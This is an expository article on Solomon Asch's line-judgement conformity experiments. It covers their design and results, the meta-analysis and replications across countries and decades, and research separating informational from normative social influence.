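# Social conformity in judgement: why people agree with a majority that is wrong

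## Asch's line experiment and what it measured

In social psychology, conformity means changing what one says or believes to match other people. It takes many forms, from fashions in dress to party politics, and in most of them nobody can say whether the conforming person has made a mistake. Conformity is easier to study when several people give the same wrong answer to a question with a checkable answer, and one more person must answer after hearing them. That person quite often repeats the mistake. People face a similar situation outside the laboratory when they vote on a committee after hearing colleagues vote, or see a film's average score before rating it.

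Much of the research goes back to Solomon Asch (1907–1996), who joined the psychology department at Swarthmore College in 1947. He began his line experiments in 1951, according to Swarthmore College's *1951 Psychologist Solomon Asch's Famous Experiments*. At the time, he and his colleagues were making the department a leading centre of Gestalt psychology, which studied how people perceive organised wholes.

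Asch doubted earlier studies in which psychologists asked students for their opinions, told them what a majority or some experts thought, and then asked again. Many students moved toward the majority. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, wrote that the ease of getting this result made him suspicious, because the students might simply have been giving the answers they thought a good subject should give. Matters of taste also have no right answer. Muzafer Sherif's well-known 1935 experiment had the same problem. He asked people in a dark room how far a point of light moved, when it was actually still and only seemed to move. People's estimates converged when they made them together, but, as Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* explains, without a correct answer it is hard to tell whether anyone had given way to the others. Asch wanted a question with an answer so obvious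 that only the group's influence was likely to explain a mistake.

### How the experiment ran

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the fullest account of the experiment. A student agreed to help with an experiment on "visual discrimination" that was supposedly one person short. When he arrived, a handful of other students were waiting. All of them were confederates, people who posed as participants and gave answers the experimenter had set. He was the only real participant.

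Seven to nine men sat in two rows in a classroom. The confederates left the second-to-last seat in the speaking order empty, so that the lone subject would hear nearly everyone else answer before him without feeling singled out. Two white cards stood on the ledge of the blackboard. The left card showed one vertical black line, the standard. The right card showed three lines, numbered 1 to 3, one of them exactly as long as the standard. The experimenter read the instructions aloud, asked everyone to be as accurate as possible, and called on each man in turn to say the number of the matching line.

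The first confederate had the answers on a small card that he could check unnoticed, and the rest copied him. Asch had told the confederates to speak clearly and firmly, but not to argue with the lone subject, look straight at him or act surprised at his answers. The experimenter wrote down every answer without comment. So the pressure came almost entirely from hearing the same number several times. The session took about 20 minutes.

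Asch showed nine pairs of cards twice without a break, making 18 trials. On six of them, including the first two, the confederates answered correctly, which gave them some credibility. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer. These 12 used only three sets of lines, each shown four times. For each set, the confederates twice chose the wrong line that was closer in length to the standard and twice chose the one that was further off.

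| Standard (and correct match) | Nearer wrong line | Further wrong line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 inches | 3¾ inches | 4¼ inches |
| 5 inches | 4 inches | 6½ inches |
| 8 inches | 6¾ inches | 6¼ inches |

The differences between the lines were easy to see, and Asch confirmed this with a control group of 37 students from a comparable college. They made the same comparisons but wrote their answers on a form without knowing what their neighbours had put. On the critical comparisons, 35 students made no mistakes, one made a single mistake and one made two, a total of three wrong answers in 444, or 0.7%. The design depends on this low error rate. If people answering independently had been wrong 20% of the time, a wrong answer in the group might have been the subject's own misjudgement. Because they were almost never wrong, the majority's influence must explain practically every error in the main experiment.

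### What the 123 subjects did

The main series had 123 lone subjects from three colleges, none of them Swarthmore. All were white men aged 17 to 25. On the critical trials they gave 542 wrong answers out of 1,476, which Asch reported as 36.8%. When the majority was right, they made only three errors in 738 answers. The control group made six errors in 222 answers on the same trials, so a correct majority may have helped slightly, but the errors are too few to be sure.

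The 36.8% counts every wrong answer, including some that did not match the majority's. When the confederates chose the line that was furthest off, lone subjects sometimes chose the other wrong line. This happened 50 times, and in 49 of them the chosen line was between the correct length and the majority's. Asch read these answers as compromises, which seems right, because subjects almost never chose the other wrong line when it erred in the opposite direction from the majority's choice. The other 492 wrong answers matched the majority's. They made up exactly one third of all answers on critical trials, and this share is the conformity rate in the strict sense. The usual figure is still 36.8%, and for most purposes the difference does not matter.

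What does matter is how unevenly the errors fell. Asch printed the number of people at every score from 0 to 12, and grouping his scores gives this:

| Wrong answers out of 12 | People | Wrong answers they gave in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 35 | 79 |
| 4 to 7 | 24 | 129 |
| 8 to 11 | 29 | 262 |
| 12 | 6 | 72 |

The most common number of errors, by a wide margin, was zero. Twenty-nine people, just under a quarter, never gave a wrong answer, and the other 94 did so at least once. The 35 people who went wrong eight times or more were 28% of the subjects but made 62% of the errors, and six people went wrong every time. These high counts pulled the mean up to 4.4 errors, well above the median of three.

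Error rates also varied between trials. Only 17% of subjects erred on the first critical trial, while 54% did on the fourth. Asch found no link between the size of the majority's error and the number of subjects who followed it, though he tested only a narrow range of error sizes here. Subjects made more errors when the standard line was longer.

### One average, many mixtures

Popular accounts often misreport the average share of wrong answers as the share of people who conformed. LibreTexts' *The Asch Experiment*, an open textbook page, reports that "over a third of subjects" conformed. Simply Psychology reports that "about one third (32%) of the participants" did, although the summary at the top of the same page correctly refers to a third of answers. The 32% probably comes from the first report of the experiments, *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments*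 (Asch, 1951), which found that 68% of answers were correct, leaving 32% wrong, and that 26% of people were never swayed.

A third of answers and a third of people are different quantities, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. In each of three rooms, twelve people are tested one at a time on twelve critical trials, so each room produces 144 answers.

| | How the twelve people behave | Answers that follow the majority | People who yield at least once |
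|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | Everyone yields four times | 48 of 144 | 12 of 12 |
| Room B | Four people always yield, eight never do | 48 of 144 | 4 of 12 |
| Room C | Three never yield, three yield twice, three five times, three nine times | 48 of 144 | 9 of 12 |

The conformity rate is one third in every room, so you can't distinguish the rooms by the average alone. Only in Room B did a third of the people conform. A psychologist who saw Room A would look for some mild pressure that acts on everybody, while one who saw Room B would look for whatever separates the four people who conformed from the eight who didn't.

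Asch's subjects looked most like Room C. They did not fit Room A, where everybody is equally inclined to yield and luck decides the rest. If each of the 123 subjects had a 36.7% chance of error on each critical trial, independently of the other trials, the chance of getting through all twelve without an error would be 0.633 to the twelfth power, or about 0.4%. On average, roughly 0.5 subjects would make no errors and about four would make eight or more. Asch found 29 and 35 respectively, so his subjects differed greatly in how likely they were to yield.

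Individual participants were also consistent. Because the second nine trials repeated the first nine, Asch could compare each man with himself. Those who made no errors in the first half averaged 0.33 errors in the second, while those who erred on all six critical trials in the first half averaged 5.7 in the second. The group's mean barely rose, from 2.11 to 2.29, so twenty minutes of opposition did not wear people down. Asch wrote that this consistency might come from a lasting trait or from the situation, since a person who happens to yield or resist early on may feel committed to that course and continue. His experiment could not decide between these explanations because he had observed the participants in only one situation.

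Thirty-nine of the 123 participants, or 32%, answered incorrectly on more than half of the critical trials. This is a different count from the one in the textbooks, and its similarity to the average error rate is a coincidence.

Students' colleges did not explain the differences in how often they erred, since error rates at the three colleges did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The largest group, 70 students at a small private college that prized self-reliance, erred on 33% of critical trials, compared with 43% for 25 students at a big-city college and 39% for 28 students at a state teachers college. Asch admitted that this puzzled him because the students' backgrounds were so different. He suggested that the private-college students may have had a harder test because they often faced friends and acquaintances they would have to see again.

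### Yielding and independence

The headline figure also means that lone subjects gave the correct answer 63.2% of the time, even though everyone who had spoken before them had given a wrong one. Asch cared about these correct answers at least as much as about the errors. He put "Independence" before "Conformity" in the title of the 1956 monograph, and complained in its opening pages that psychologists had treated slavish submission as the model for all social influence. He wrote that the effect of the majority was "by no means complete, or even the strongest force at work"; the lines themselves had a stronger effect.

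Little of this has reached students. Harford (2015), in *The truth about our norm core*, describes a 1990 survey in which the psychologists Ronald Friend, Yvonne Rafferty and Dana Bramel found that textbooks typically stressed the conformity in Asch's results. A later check by Richard Griggs found a stronger bias. Jarrett (2015), in *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased*, reports that of the 20 then-current introductory textbooks Griggs examined, 14 gave the share of answers that followed the majority and one gave the larger share that did not. Sixteen mentioned that about 75% of people yielded at least once, but none mentioned that 95% resisted at least once.

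Those last two percentages come from the same 123 people and the same measure, which suggests that "at least once" is a poor measure, since it classes nearly everyone as both a conformist and a rebel. Cognition and Culture's *On conformism among social psychologists* discusses an article by Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer that objects to the practice on other grounds. Hodges and Geyer argue that analysts who count a person as conforming after a single agreement assume that people should report their own view every time and give no weight to anyone else's. They doubt that occasionally agreeing with the others is a failure of either reasoning or honesty.

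Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *The line between conformity and resistance*, go further and argue that dissent was the main result. Subjects dissented about twice as often as they yielded, even though the set-up favoured yielding, because a dissenter risked ridicule while a wrong answer about a line had no consequences he cared about. This is a fair correction to the textbooks, but the errors still matter when compared with the control group's. Hearing a few people give the wrong number raised the error rate from under 1% to more than a third, although nobody threatened the subjects or offered them a reason. An effect that large on such an easy task needs explaining, even though most answers were correct.

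### Two kinds of influence

The standard terms for explaining conformity date from 1955, when Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, complained that researchers were using "group influence" to mean several different things, and distinguished two of them. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", as when a person treats someone else's answer as evidence about the line. Normative influence is an influence to meet other people's expectations, which in practice means agreeing in order to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two usually occur together but that either can occur without the other. A person can say what the others say without believing it, and can also accept an opponent's belief as good evidence without wanting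 to agree with him.

A second pair of terms describes what a person ends up believing, rather than why they agree. Public compliance is saying what the group says without believing it, and private acceptance is coming to believe it. Normative influence tends to produce compliance and informational influence tends to produce acceptance, so writers sometimes confuse the two pairs. Asch's scores cannot separate compliance from acceptance, because a student who said "two" to avoid looking foolish got the same score as one who had decided that line two was the match. Asch therefore interviewed every subject afterwards.

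The last term, task uncertainty, is how unsure a person is of the right answer before hearing anyone else. Deutsch and Gerard expected it to make people more open to both kinds of influence. This is plausible for hard questions, where copying other people may be sensible.

Asch's question was easy. Students in the control group, working by themselves, matched the lines correctly more than 99 times in 100. Deutsch and Gerard pointed out that if the lone subject's eyes had been shut, he could have staked his life on the unanimous report of several people who were looking straight at the lines and had every reason to report them correctly. With his eyes open, he had a second source that he trusted just as completely, and it contradicted the first. Some subjects always answered according to what they saw, a few always went with the majority, and most went back and forth. Even when Asch later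 increased the difference between the lines to seven inches, some people still gave the majority's answer.

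## How well the result has held up

Asch's subjects were white men at three American colleges in the early 1950s, so his result might not have held for other people. Other psychologists began repeating the experiment within a few years, and by the 1990s there were enough repetitions to combine statistically in a meta-analysis. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) covered 133 experiments from 68 reports, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries.

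The review included only experiments close to Asch's. Participants had to be at least 17, match a line to one of three others, and face a unanimous majority of two or more people who were present at the time. In 94 experiments, the majority were confederates in the same room. The other 39 used the Crutchfield set-up, in which participants sit in separate booths and see false reports of one another's answers, so the experimenter needs no confederates.

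### The size of the effect

These experiments used different numbers of critical trials, so Bond and Smith could not compare the number of errors directly. They converted each result into an effect size (d), the difference between the average scores of the people who heard a majority and the control group, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.

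Researchers usually divide the difference by a standard deviation pooled from both groups, which assumes that the two sets of scores are about equally spread out. In Asch's experiment they are not, because the control group's scores hardly vary, while those of people facing a majority run from no errors to twelve. Bond and Smith therefore used only the spread of the experimental group:

d = (mean errors with a majority − mean errors without one) ÷ standard deviation of errors with a majority

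In Asch's 1956 experiment, the lone subjects averaged 4.4 errors, with a standard deviation of about 3.8, and the control group averaged 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. Dividing the difference between the averages by the lone subjects' standard deviation gives a d of about 1.1. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation gives about 1.3, and would have given about 1.6 if Asch had tested as many controls as lone subjects, with no change in anyone's behaviour. The pooled figure is therefore a poor way to compare experiments, because it depends partly on how many controls each one tested.

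Across all 133 experiments, the average d was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.96), with more precise experiments given more weight. A typical majority therefore raised people's errors by a little less than one standard deviation. The mean conformity rate was 29%, and single experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. Experiments that used confederates and exactly Asch's 1956 lines averaged 25%, compared with his own 37%, so 25% is probably a better guess at what a new replication would find. That is still far above his control group's error rate.

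Some of the numbers used to calculate d are rough. Bond and Smith could not find a standard deviation for 33 studies, so they estimated it from the number of critical trials. For the 37 studies that had no control group, they used the results from Asch's control group. This substitution probably made little difference, because control groups in most countries made almost no errors. The exception was a study in Zaire, where the control group got 15% of its answers wrong.

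### Date, gender, group and country

The 133 results varied much more than chance would explain. Bond and Smith's test statistic would have been around 132 if sampling error had been the only source of variation, but it was 451. They looked for the causes first among the 97 American experiments, where differences between countries could not affect the results.

Bond and Smith found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. After they allowed for other differences between the experiments, the effect shrank by about 0.008 standard deviations a year, or roughly 0.3 over four decades. That is a noticeable fall from around 0.9, but most of the effect remains. Without these adjustments, an experiment's date had no statistically significant relationship with conformity. One reason may be that later experiments tested more women, who conformed somewhat more than men, which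 would have hidden part of the decline.

The average d was 1.04 in American experiments on women and 0.85 in those on men. The gap was about the same, 1.11 against 0.89, in the 17 experiments that tested both, so it probably doesn't come from differences in how researchers ran their experiments. Bond and Smith had thought the gap might narrow over the years but found no sign that it did. It is about a fifth of a standard deviation, much less than the usual difference between two people of the same sex picked at random.

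People also conformed less when the majority came from an out-group, a group they did not feel they belonged to. In a British experiment from 1990, Dominic Abrams and his colleagues told some psychology students that the other participants were psychology students from a neighbouring university, and told the rest that the other participants studied a different subject. The students conformed more when they believed the others also studied psychology, though the others were strangers in both cases. In the American experiments, an out-group majority lowered the effect by about 0.2 standard deviations. But only 12 of the 133 experiments used such a majority, and the difference was no longer significant when Bond and Smith analysed all the countries together.

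Bond and Smith were mainly interested in culture. Psychologists call a country individualist if people there generally feel free to put their own goals ahead of those of their family, employer or community, and collectivist if people think it right to put the group's goals first. Bond and Smith took each country's scores from three large international surveys of values, run by different researchers on different kinds of people. On all three, conformity was higher in collectivist countries. The scores also predicted conformity better than any other factor in the analysis, including the size of the majority.

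Three surveys agree, which is reassuring, but there is little evidence from outside the West. Ten of the 17 countries contributed only one experiment each. In *Conformity*, a chapter of an open textbook, Adetula, Adetula and colleagues point out that 116 of the 133 experiments came from the United States and Europe, and call for more work in Africa. The surveys also measured the values of other people in each country, so Bond and Smith had to assume that the students in the experiments shared those values.

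Individual countries do not always fit the pattern either. Researchers found more conformity than Asch did in Zimbabwe, Ghana and Fiji, but about the same amount in Brazil, Lebanon and Hong Kong. In 1970, Robert Frager found less conformity in Japan than in a comparable American experiment, and some signs of people deliberately going against the majority. Frager's majorities were strangers. When Thomas Williams and Shunya Sogon later used groups of friends in Japan, conformity was much higher than among strangers, so collectivism may mean going along with one's own group rather than with people in general. A 2008 Japanese study of 40 male students found a rate of 25%, the same as the average for strict replications.

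Bond and Smith also doubted whether "conformity" was the right word everywhere. Where people value harmony highly, someone who agrees aloud but privately disagrees may be showing tact. A higher rate of conformity in such a country doesn't necessarily mean that people there trust their eyes less or believe what the majority says.

Date, gender, majority size and the other features together explained only about 18% of the variation in effect size among the American experiments (a multiple correlation of 0.43). When Bond and Smith looked only at American experiments that used Asch's 1956 lines, with or without small changes, the same features explained about 44%. Much of the unexplained variation may therefore come from researchers changing the procedure in ways that nobody recorded or coded.

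### The failures

The best-known failure to replicate Asch's result came from Britain in 1980, when Stuart Perrin and Christopher Spencer repeated the experiment with university students and, according to Simply Psychology, found almost no conformity. They called the Asch effect "a child of its time" and argued that students around 1980 had learned to value individuality and question the status quo, while Asch had tested his during the McCarthy era, when many Americans had reason to fear standing out.

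Perrin and Spencer's other results make it hard to accept a change in the national mood as the whole explanation. When they tested young offenders with probation officers as the confederates, conformity was about as high as Asch's, according to Psychology Rocks' *Studies of conformity* (2019), a teaching handout. They also found much more conformity among unemployed West Indians in Britain than among the white students. All these groups lived in the same country at the same time. A young offender may well feel he has more to lose by contradicting several probation officers than a student does by contradicting other students, which would explain why the offenders conformed more.

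Other results from the period were mixed. In 1985, Nigel Nicholson and two colleagues found a low level of conformity among British students and a slightly higher one among Americans, though the difference was not significant. Maryse Lalancette and Lionel Standing found no conformity in 1990, when they tried a variant of the experiment on Canadian students. Bond and Smith mention this result but do not mark it as one of the experiments in their average, so the 29% does not reflect it. Studies in Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal between 1981 and 1995 found rates comparable to Asch's.

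Researchers offered historical explanations for nearly every rise and fall in conformity. Knud Larsen, who ran the experiment three times in the United States, attributed a low rate in 1974 to the questioning attitude of the Vietnam years, a higher one in 1979 to the decline of student activism, and a somewhat lower one in 1988 to a possible revival of protest. Nicholson and his colleagues suggested that the Falklands war had made British students more cohesive than those Perrin and Spencer had tested. In *Conformity in the Asch experiment*, Lamb and Alsikafi (1980) expected conformity to be rising, because the sociologist David Riesman had argued that modern societies produce more "other-directed" people, who take their cues from those around them. They found higher rates than earlier studies had.

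These explanations can't all be right, and Bond and Smith objected that researchers had mostly thought of them after seeing their results, without measuring the attitudes they cited as causes. They tested Larsen's idea that conformity fell and then rose again, and found that a straight decline fitted the American results just as well. Chance is also a more plausible explanation than many of these researchers allowed. Because individuals differ so much, Bond and Smith put the margin of error on an early average of Asch's at ten percentage points in either direction. Two small experiments could easily differ by that much without any change in society. But chance can't plausibly explain Perrin and Spencer's rate of nearly zero if the true rate was anywhere near Asch's, so something about their students, or how the students understood the situation, must have been different.

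### The experiment in Bern

Recent researchers have seldom repeated the line experiment as Asch ran it. Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, found 41 experimental articles published from 2004 to 2022. Many of these adapted the task for children or replaced the lines with material such as moral dilemmas, cartoons or punishments for sexual harassment. Capuano and Chekroun consider the effect so well established that researchers don't need to keep testing whether it exists.

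Muamer Ušto and two colleagues published one of the closer replications in 2019, from Bosnia and Herzegovina. Participants followed the majority on about 35% of critical trials, close to Asch's rate, but only 59% of them did so at least once, compared with 76% of Asch's. Those who did must therefore have yielded more often, on around 60% of critical trials compared with just under half in Asch's experiment.

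The largest recent replication of the line task seems to be by Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*. They recruited 210 people on the University of Bern campus in spring 2021 and kept 202, after excluding four who failed an attention check, three who had seen through the experiment and one whose gender did not fit their categories. Each participant sat in the fifth of six numbered seats, with confederates in the other five, and called out answers to ten line problems. The confederates gave the right answer on four problems and a wrong one on six.

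Asch's subjects may have gone along with the group only because a wrong answer cost them nothing. To test this, Franzen and Mader offered about half of their participants in Bern, chosen at random, one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of the 20 francs everyone received for taking part. A participant with this offer who followed the majority every time gave up six francs.

Participants gave wrong answers on 33% of critical trials without this payment and 25% with it, an average of 1.97 and 1.47 errors out of six. The difference is statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 1 to 16 percentage points. Since a quarter of answers were still wrong with payment, indifference to a pointless task cannot be the main reason that people yield. However, one franc is not much money, and Franzen and Mader leave open whether a larger sum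 would remove the effect. Other experiments with payment have given mixed results, partly because some used harder questions.

Franzen and Mader call their 33% "a perfect replication" of Asch's 36.8%, which is a little strong. Their statistical test appears to compare averages for 18 trials, twelve of Asch's and six of their own, and the averages vary so much that the test could easily miss a real difference. Among unpaid participants, errors ranged from 10% on one critical trial to 47% on another. The experiment also had no control group of people judging alone. Participants made almost no mistakes when the confederates were right, but they could have got those answers by copying. Some problems were deliberately difficult, with small differences between the lines, so a few errors may have been ordinary misjudgements.

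After judging the lines, the same groups answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. In some groups the confederates said yes to the first question and no to the rest, and in the others they did the reverse.

| Should this group have more power or freedom? | Said yes after the group said yes | Said yes after the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
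| Employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average difference is 38 percentage points, so the answers depended heavily on what five strangers had just said. Franzen and Mader describe this as astonishingly close to the result for the lines, but the two figures are hard to compare. People judging the lines alone almost always get the length right, so a majority that gives the correct length can hardly change their answers. On a political question, a majority can pull people toward yes or toward no, and the 38 points combine both pulls. Nobody answered the political questions without hearing a group first, so we can't tell how far either majority moved people's answers. The questions were also mild and general, and Franzen and Mader note that participants may rarely have thought about them.

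### Who conforms

Asch had left open whether some people yield more than others because of a lasting trait. In 1955 Richard Crutchfield, after whom the set-up with booths is named, reported that people who conformed less had more intellectual competence, self-control and leadership ability, among many other qualities. The study had only 50 people, and its staff judged their competence by impression.

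Franzen and Mader used standard questionnaires to measure self-esteem, the need for social approval and the "Big Five" personality traits, and a short pattern-completion test to measure intelligence. Only openness, the Big Five trait that covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, predicted how often a person conformed. More open people conformed less, as Franzen and Mader had expected, but the questionnaire had just two questions for each trait, and they say that the result needs repeating. An earlier experiment, in which 102 female students rated how funny some unfunny cartoons were, found links between conformity and three of the other traits, but none with openness. In Franzen and Mader's experiment in Bern, women conformed slightly more than men, but the difference was not significant at the usual level.

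Crude questionnaires can miss a real connection, so these results do not rule out a lasting tendency to conform. They do suggest that any such tendency is not simply low intelligence or low self-esteem.

### Suspicion, students and missing studies

Experiments that use confederates depend on the subject believing in them. Bond and Smith thought it unlikely that the deception had worked on every participant, and suggested that suspicion might explain some of the large differences between experiments. Suspicion could distort the result in either direction, since a subject who sees through the act might conform to please the experimenter or deliberately resist. Lamb and Alsikafi predicted that people who already knew about the experiment would conform more than others. They did not find this, and proposed that some become "defiant subjects", who resist because they know what the experimenter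 is looking for. They thought such defiance might also partly explain Larsen's low conformity rate in 1974.

In Bern, Franzen and Mader asked participants at the end what they thought the study was about. Besides the three they had already excluded, 24 mentioned group pressure or conformity. Excluding these 24 as well did not substantially change the results. This is useful evidence, though some participants may have had suspicions they didn't write down, and others may have guessed the purpose only when asked.

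Kazuo Mori and Miho Arai tested conformity without actors. According to the British Psychological Society, they gave 104 people filter glasses, like those for 3-D films, and tested them in groups of four. Everyone looked at the same display, but one person in each group wore glasses that made a different line appear to match, so the majority gave sincere answers. In a comment under the Association for Psychological Science's *Asch Lives On* (2011), the researchers reported that women in the minority conformed and men did not. The women's rate was similar to the one Asch had found, so bad acting and suspicion of actors cannot explain every case of conformity. But with one minority member in each group, the experiment tested conformity in only 16 women and 10 men, and ten men are too few to show that men do not conform.

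Bond and Smith found no difference in conformity between students and other people in the American experiments, which makes the reliance on student samples less of a worry, at least for Americans. They had few comparisons, since 105 of the 133 experiments used students and only 15 clearly used anyone else, including prisoners and company employees. The participants in Bern were also students.

The experiments in Bond and Smith's meta-analysis were small, averaging 35 people each, so any single result is unreliable. The average of all 133 is more reliable, but it would overstate conformity if small experiments that found none stayed unpublished. Bond and Smith searched for doctoral dissertations, which are more likely to remain available when they find no effect, and included about ten. They reported no test for missing studies, and they left out nine eligible ones because the published results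 lacked the necessary detail.

There would have to be a great many unpublished studies to explain the effect away. Halving the average would take about 130 unpublished experiments with no effect, roughly one for every experiment that Bond and Smith found. Once Asch's result was famous, a failure to repeat it was also worth publishing, as with Lalancette and Standing's "Asch fails again". Selective publication may well have raised the 29% somewhat, but it is much less likely to have produced an effect that appeared in almost every experiment and again in Bern with nearly a hundred unpaid participants.

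## Wanting to be right and wanting to be accepted

People may yield to a majority because they want to be right (informational influence) or because they want to be accepted (normative influence). The conformity rate can't show how much yielding comes from each. Psychologists have tried to find out by asking people why they yielded, and by changing the experiment so that people had less reason to seek the others' approval or less reason to trust them.

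### What the subjects told Asch

Asch and his colleagues interviewed each subject straight after the session, at first without telling him about the confederates. Of 44 men asked whether the disagreements had concerned them, 82% said yes, and those who had yielded often were no more likely to say so than those who had held out. Of 47 men, 40% said they had doubted their eyesight. Temptation was more closely linked to yielding. Among men with three or more errors, 85% said they had sometimes felt tempted to answer as the others did, compared with 45% of those with two or fewer.

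Some of those who yielded had come to believe the majority. One 20-year-old, who made ten errors, had poor physical coordination and expected to do badly in physical tests. His own choice often still looked best to him, but he assumed that the others were right. He told the interviewer that he didn't mind disagreeing with people. His case is about the closest in the interviews to pure informational influence.

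Other men knew the right answer and hid it. Asch's "classic example" was a man who made eight errors. He said that the majority's answers had kept looking wrong and that he had mainly wanted "to merge into the group". He worried about making people angry or seeming peculiar, and he found it harder to give the majority's answer than his own. Yet when the interviewer asked why he had followed the others, he first said that he had probably been wrong, and only then that he hadn't wanted to make a fool of himself.

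Asch did not report how many men yielded for each reason, and he wrote that many had several reasons, some of them contradictory. Another man with eight errors was convinced that seven people couldn't all be wrong, did not want to be the only one disagreeing, and was anxious not to spoil the experimenter's statistics. A subject may want to please the experimenter as well as the other participants, and the experimenter is still there when the others can't see or hear the subject.

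Some men decided that the majority was right but still reported what they saw. An 18-year-old who yielded only once thought the others were probably correct, but explained that "the experiment required an accurate answer". The majority had changed these men's beliefs but not their answers, so counting errors can miss informational influence altogether.

An obvious weakness of the interviews is that the men had something to be embarrassed about. When interviewers asked 58 of them how often they had gone against their own first choice, their answers were too low by an average of four. One man with ten errors said he had done it "two times, to be precise". Poor memory can't explain much of this, because when interviewers asked another 49 men how often they had disagreed with the group, their answers were too low by less than one on average. A man who had yielded to fit in also had a reason to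 say he had believed the majority, since an honest mistake is less embarrassing. The interviews therefore probably understate normative influence.

A very few men insisted that they had always named the line that looked equal. The interviewers tested whether sight had changed by explaining the experiment and then showing the lines again to men who had erred six times or more. They now matched the lines correctly, and some could hardly believe their earlier answers. Asch thought it far-fetched that the majority had altered how long the lines looked. He wrote that these men had more probably tried to see what the others apparently saw, become confused, and adopted the majority's answer without noticing.

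According to this explanation, the majority changed how people chose an answer but not what they saw. Asch had no direct test of this. His colleague Dorothy Dinnerstein suggested asking people how the lines looked to them, instead of which lines were equal. Other people's answers are poor evidence of how a line looks to oneself, so anyone who still followed the majority would presumably be doing it to fit in.

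### Hiding the answer

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two motives by experiment. Their 101 participants, from psychology courses at New York University, judged Asch's lines twice. In one series the lines stayed in view. In the other, the experimenter took them away about three seconds before the first person answered, so everyone had to answer from memory. Each series had 12 critical trials, which gave a participant 24 chances to follow the majority.

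Some participants sat face to face with three confederates, whom they had never met, and answered aloud. Others took part anonymously, in a version of the Crutchfield set-up in which partitions separated four real participants. They answered by pressing buttons and watched lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. Each was told that he was Subject No. 3, and an accomplice controlled the lights. A third set used the same partitions and buttons but believed they belonged to a team. The experimenter told them that twenty groups were competing and that every member of the five groups with the fewest errors would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play.

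Deutsch and Gerard also asked some participants to write down their own answer before they learned the others'. Some wrote on a sheet that they signed and handed in, and some on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away. A few used a Magic Pad, on which lifting a plastic cover erases the writing, so nobody else could know what they had written.

| Condition | People | Errors with lines in view | Errors from memory | Total out of 24 |
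|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, nothing written | 13 | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous, nothing written | 13 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, competing as a team | 15 | 5.60 | 6.87 | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, erasable pad | 11 | 1.63 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, unsigned sheet | 11 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, signed sheet | 13 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.38 |
| Face to face, unsigned sheet | 12 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
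| Face to face, signed sheet | 13 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 2.52 |

Psychologists often cite this experiment to show that people conform less when nobody can see them. Anonymity reduced the average number of errors by only about a sixth, from 7.08 to 5.92. People judging Asch's lines alone make almost no errors, so Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the anonymous participants must have been using the others' answers as evidence.

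The partitions did not remove all normative influence, so we can't conclude that five sixths of the conformity was informational. Questionnaires showed that many participants had not realised that the others couldn't tell who was answering. But a light on a panel may be less convincing than a person speaking, so the anonymous condition may have weakened informational influence too.

The difference is also less certain than it looks. Deutsch and Gerard reported that chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in a thousand. With 13 people in each condition, the standard deviation within a condition would have to be about one error or less for that to be true. In Asch's experiment, which had half as many critical trials, the standard deviation was about 3.8.

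Competing as a team had a much larger effect. Team members followed the majority on more than half of the critical trials, twice as often as other anonymous participants, although every error reduced their team's chance of winning a prize. Seven of the 15 wrote afterwards, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the others, which nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition mentioned. Deutsch and Gerard took the result as strong evidence of normative influence, which seems right for at least those seven. But the prize also gave everyone a reason to look carefully, so some participants may have trusted their team-mates' answers more than they would have trusted the answers of people with nothing to win.

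Writing an answer down first reduced conformity more than anonymity did. Among people who sat face to face, even using an unsigned sheet cut the average number of errors from 7.08 to 1.67. Deutsch and Gerard explained this as normative influence working against conformity, since people want to live up to their own expectations and to other people's expectation that they will stick to what they wrote. An erasable pad that only the writer could see reduced conformity less than either a signed or an unsigned sheet. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that people treated even the unsigned sheet as something others might read.

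Writing might also help for a simpler reason. Someone who has written "two" has judged the line before the others speak, and can't later misremember what he thought. Asch noticed that many of his own subjects protected themselves in a similar way, by deciding on an answer before the first man spoke and then keeping to it. A written answer therefore both preserves the person's own evidence and commits him to it, and the experiment doesn't show which effect mattered more.

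Across 99 participants, taking the lines away modestly raised the average number of errors, from 2.20 with the lines in view to 2.60 from memory. Since uncertainty may strengthen both kinds of influence, this result does not help distinguish them.

Hiding people's answers from the others in the room did not remove most of the conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, although it should have if people yielded mainly to avoid disapproval. Rod Bond's 2005 meta-analysis of experiments of this kind also found broadly similar levels of conformity for public and private answers. His comparison is only a rough guide, because the experiments that kept answers private may have differed in other ways. Still, it is difficult to argue from these results that fear of the other participants explains most conformity.

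### After the group has gone

Another way to tell the motives apart is to see what people think later. *Influencing and Conforming*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives the usual view that informational influence leads to real and lasting changes in belief. Someone who only wanted to be accepted should go back to their own opinion once the others have left.

The men who re-judged the lines for Asch returned to the correct answers fifteen to twenty minutes after giving the wrong ones. This is weak evidence that they had never believed the majority, because they had just learned that the majority was lying, and that would also change the mind of someone who had sincerely trusted it. The result rules out little beyond a lasting change in eyesight. A better test would ask people to judge the same lines again, alone, while they still thought the others had been sincere.

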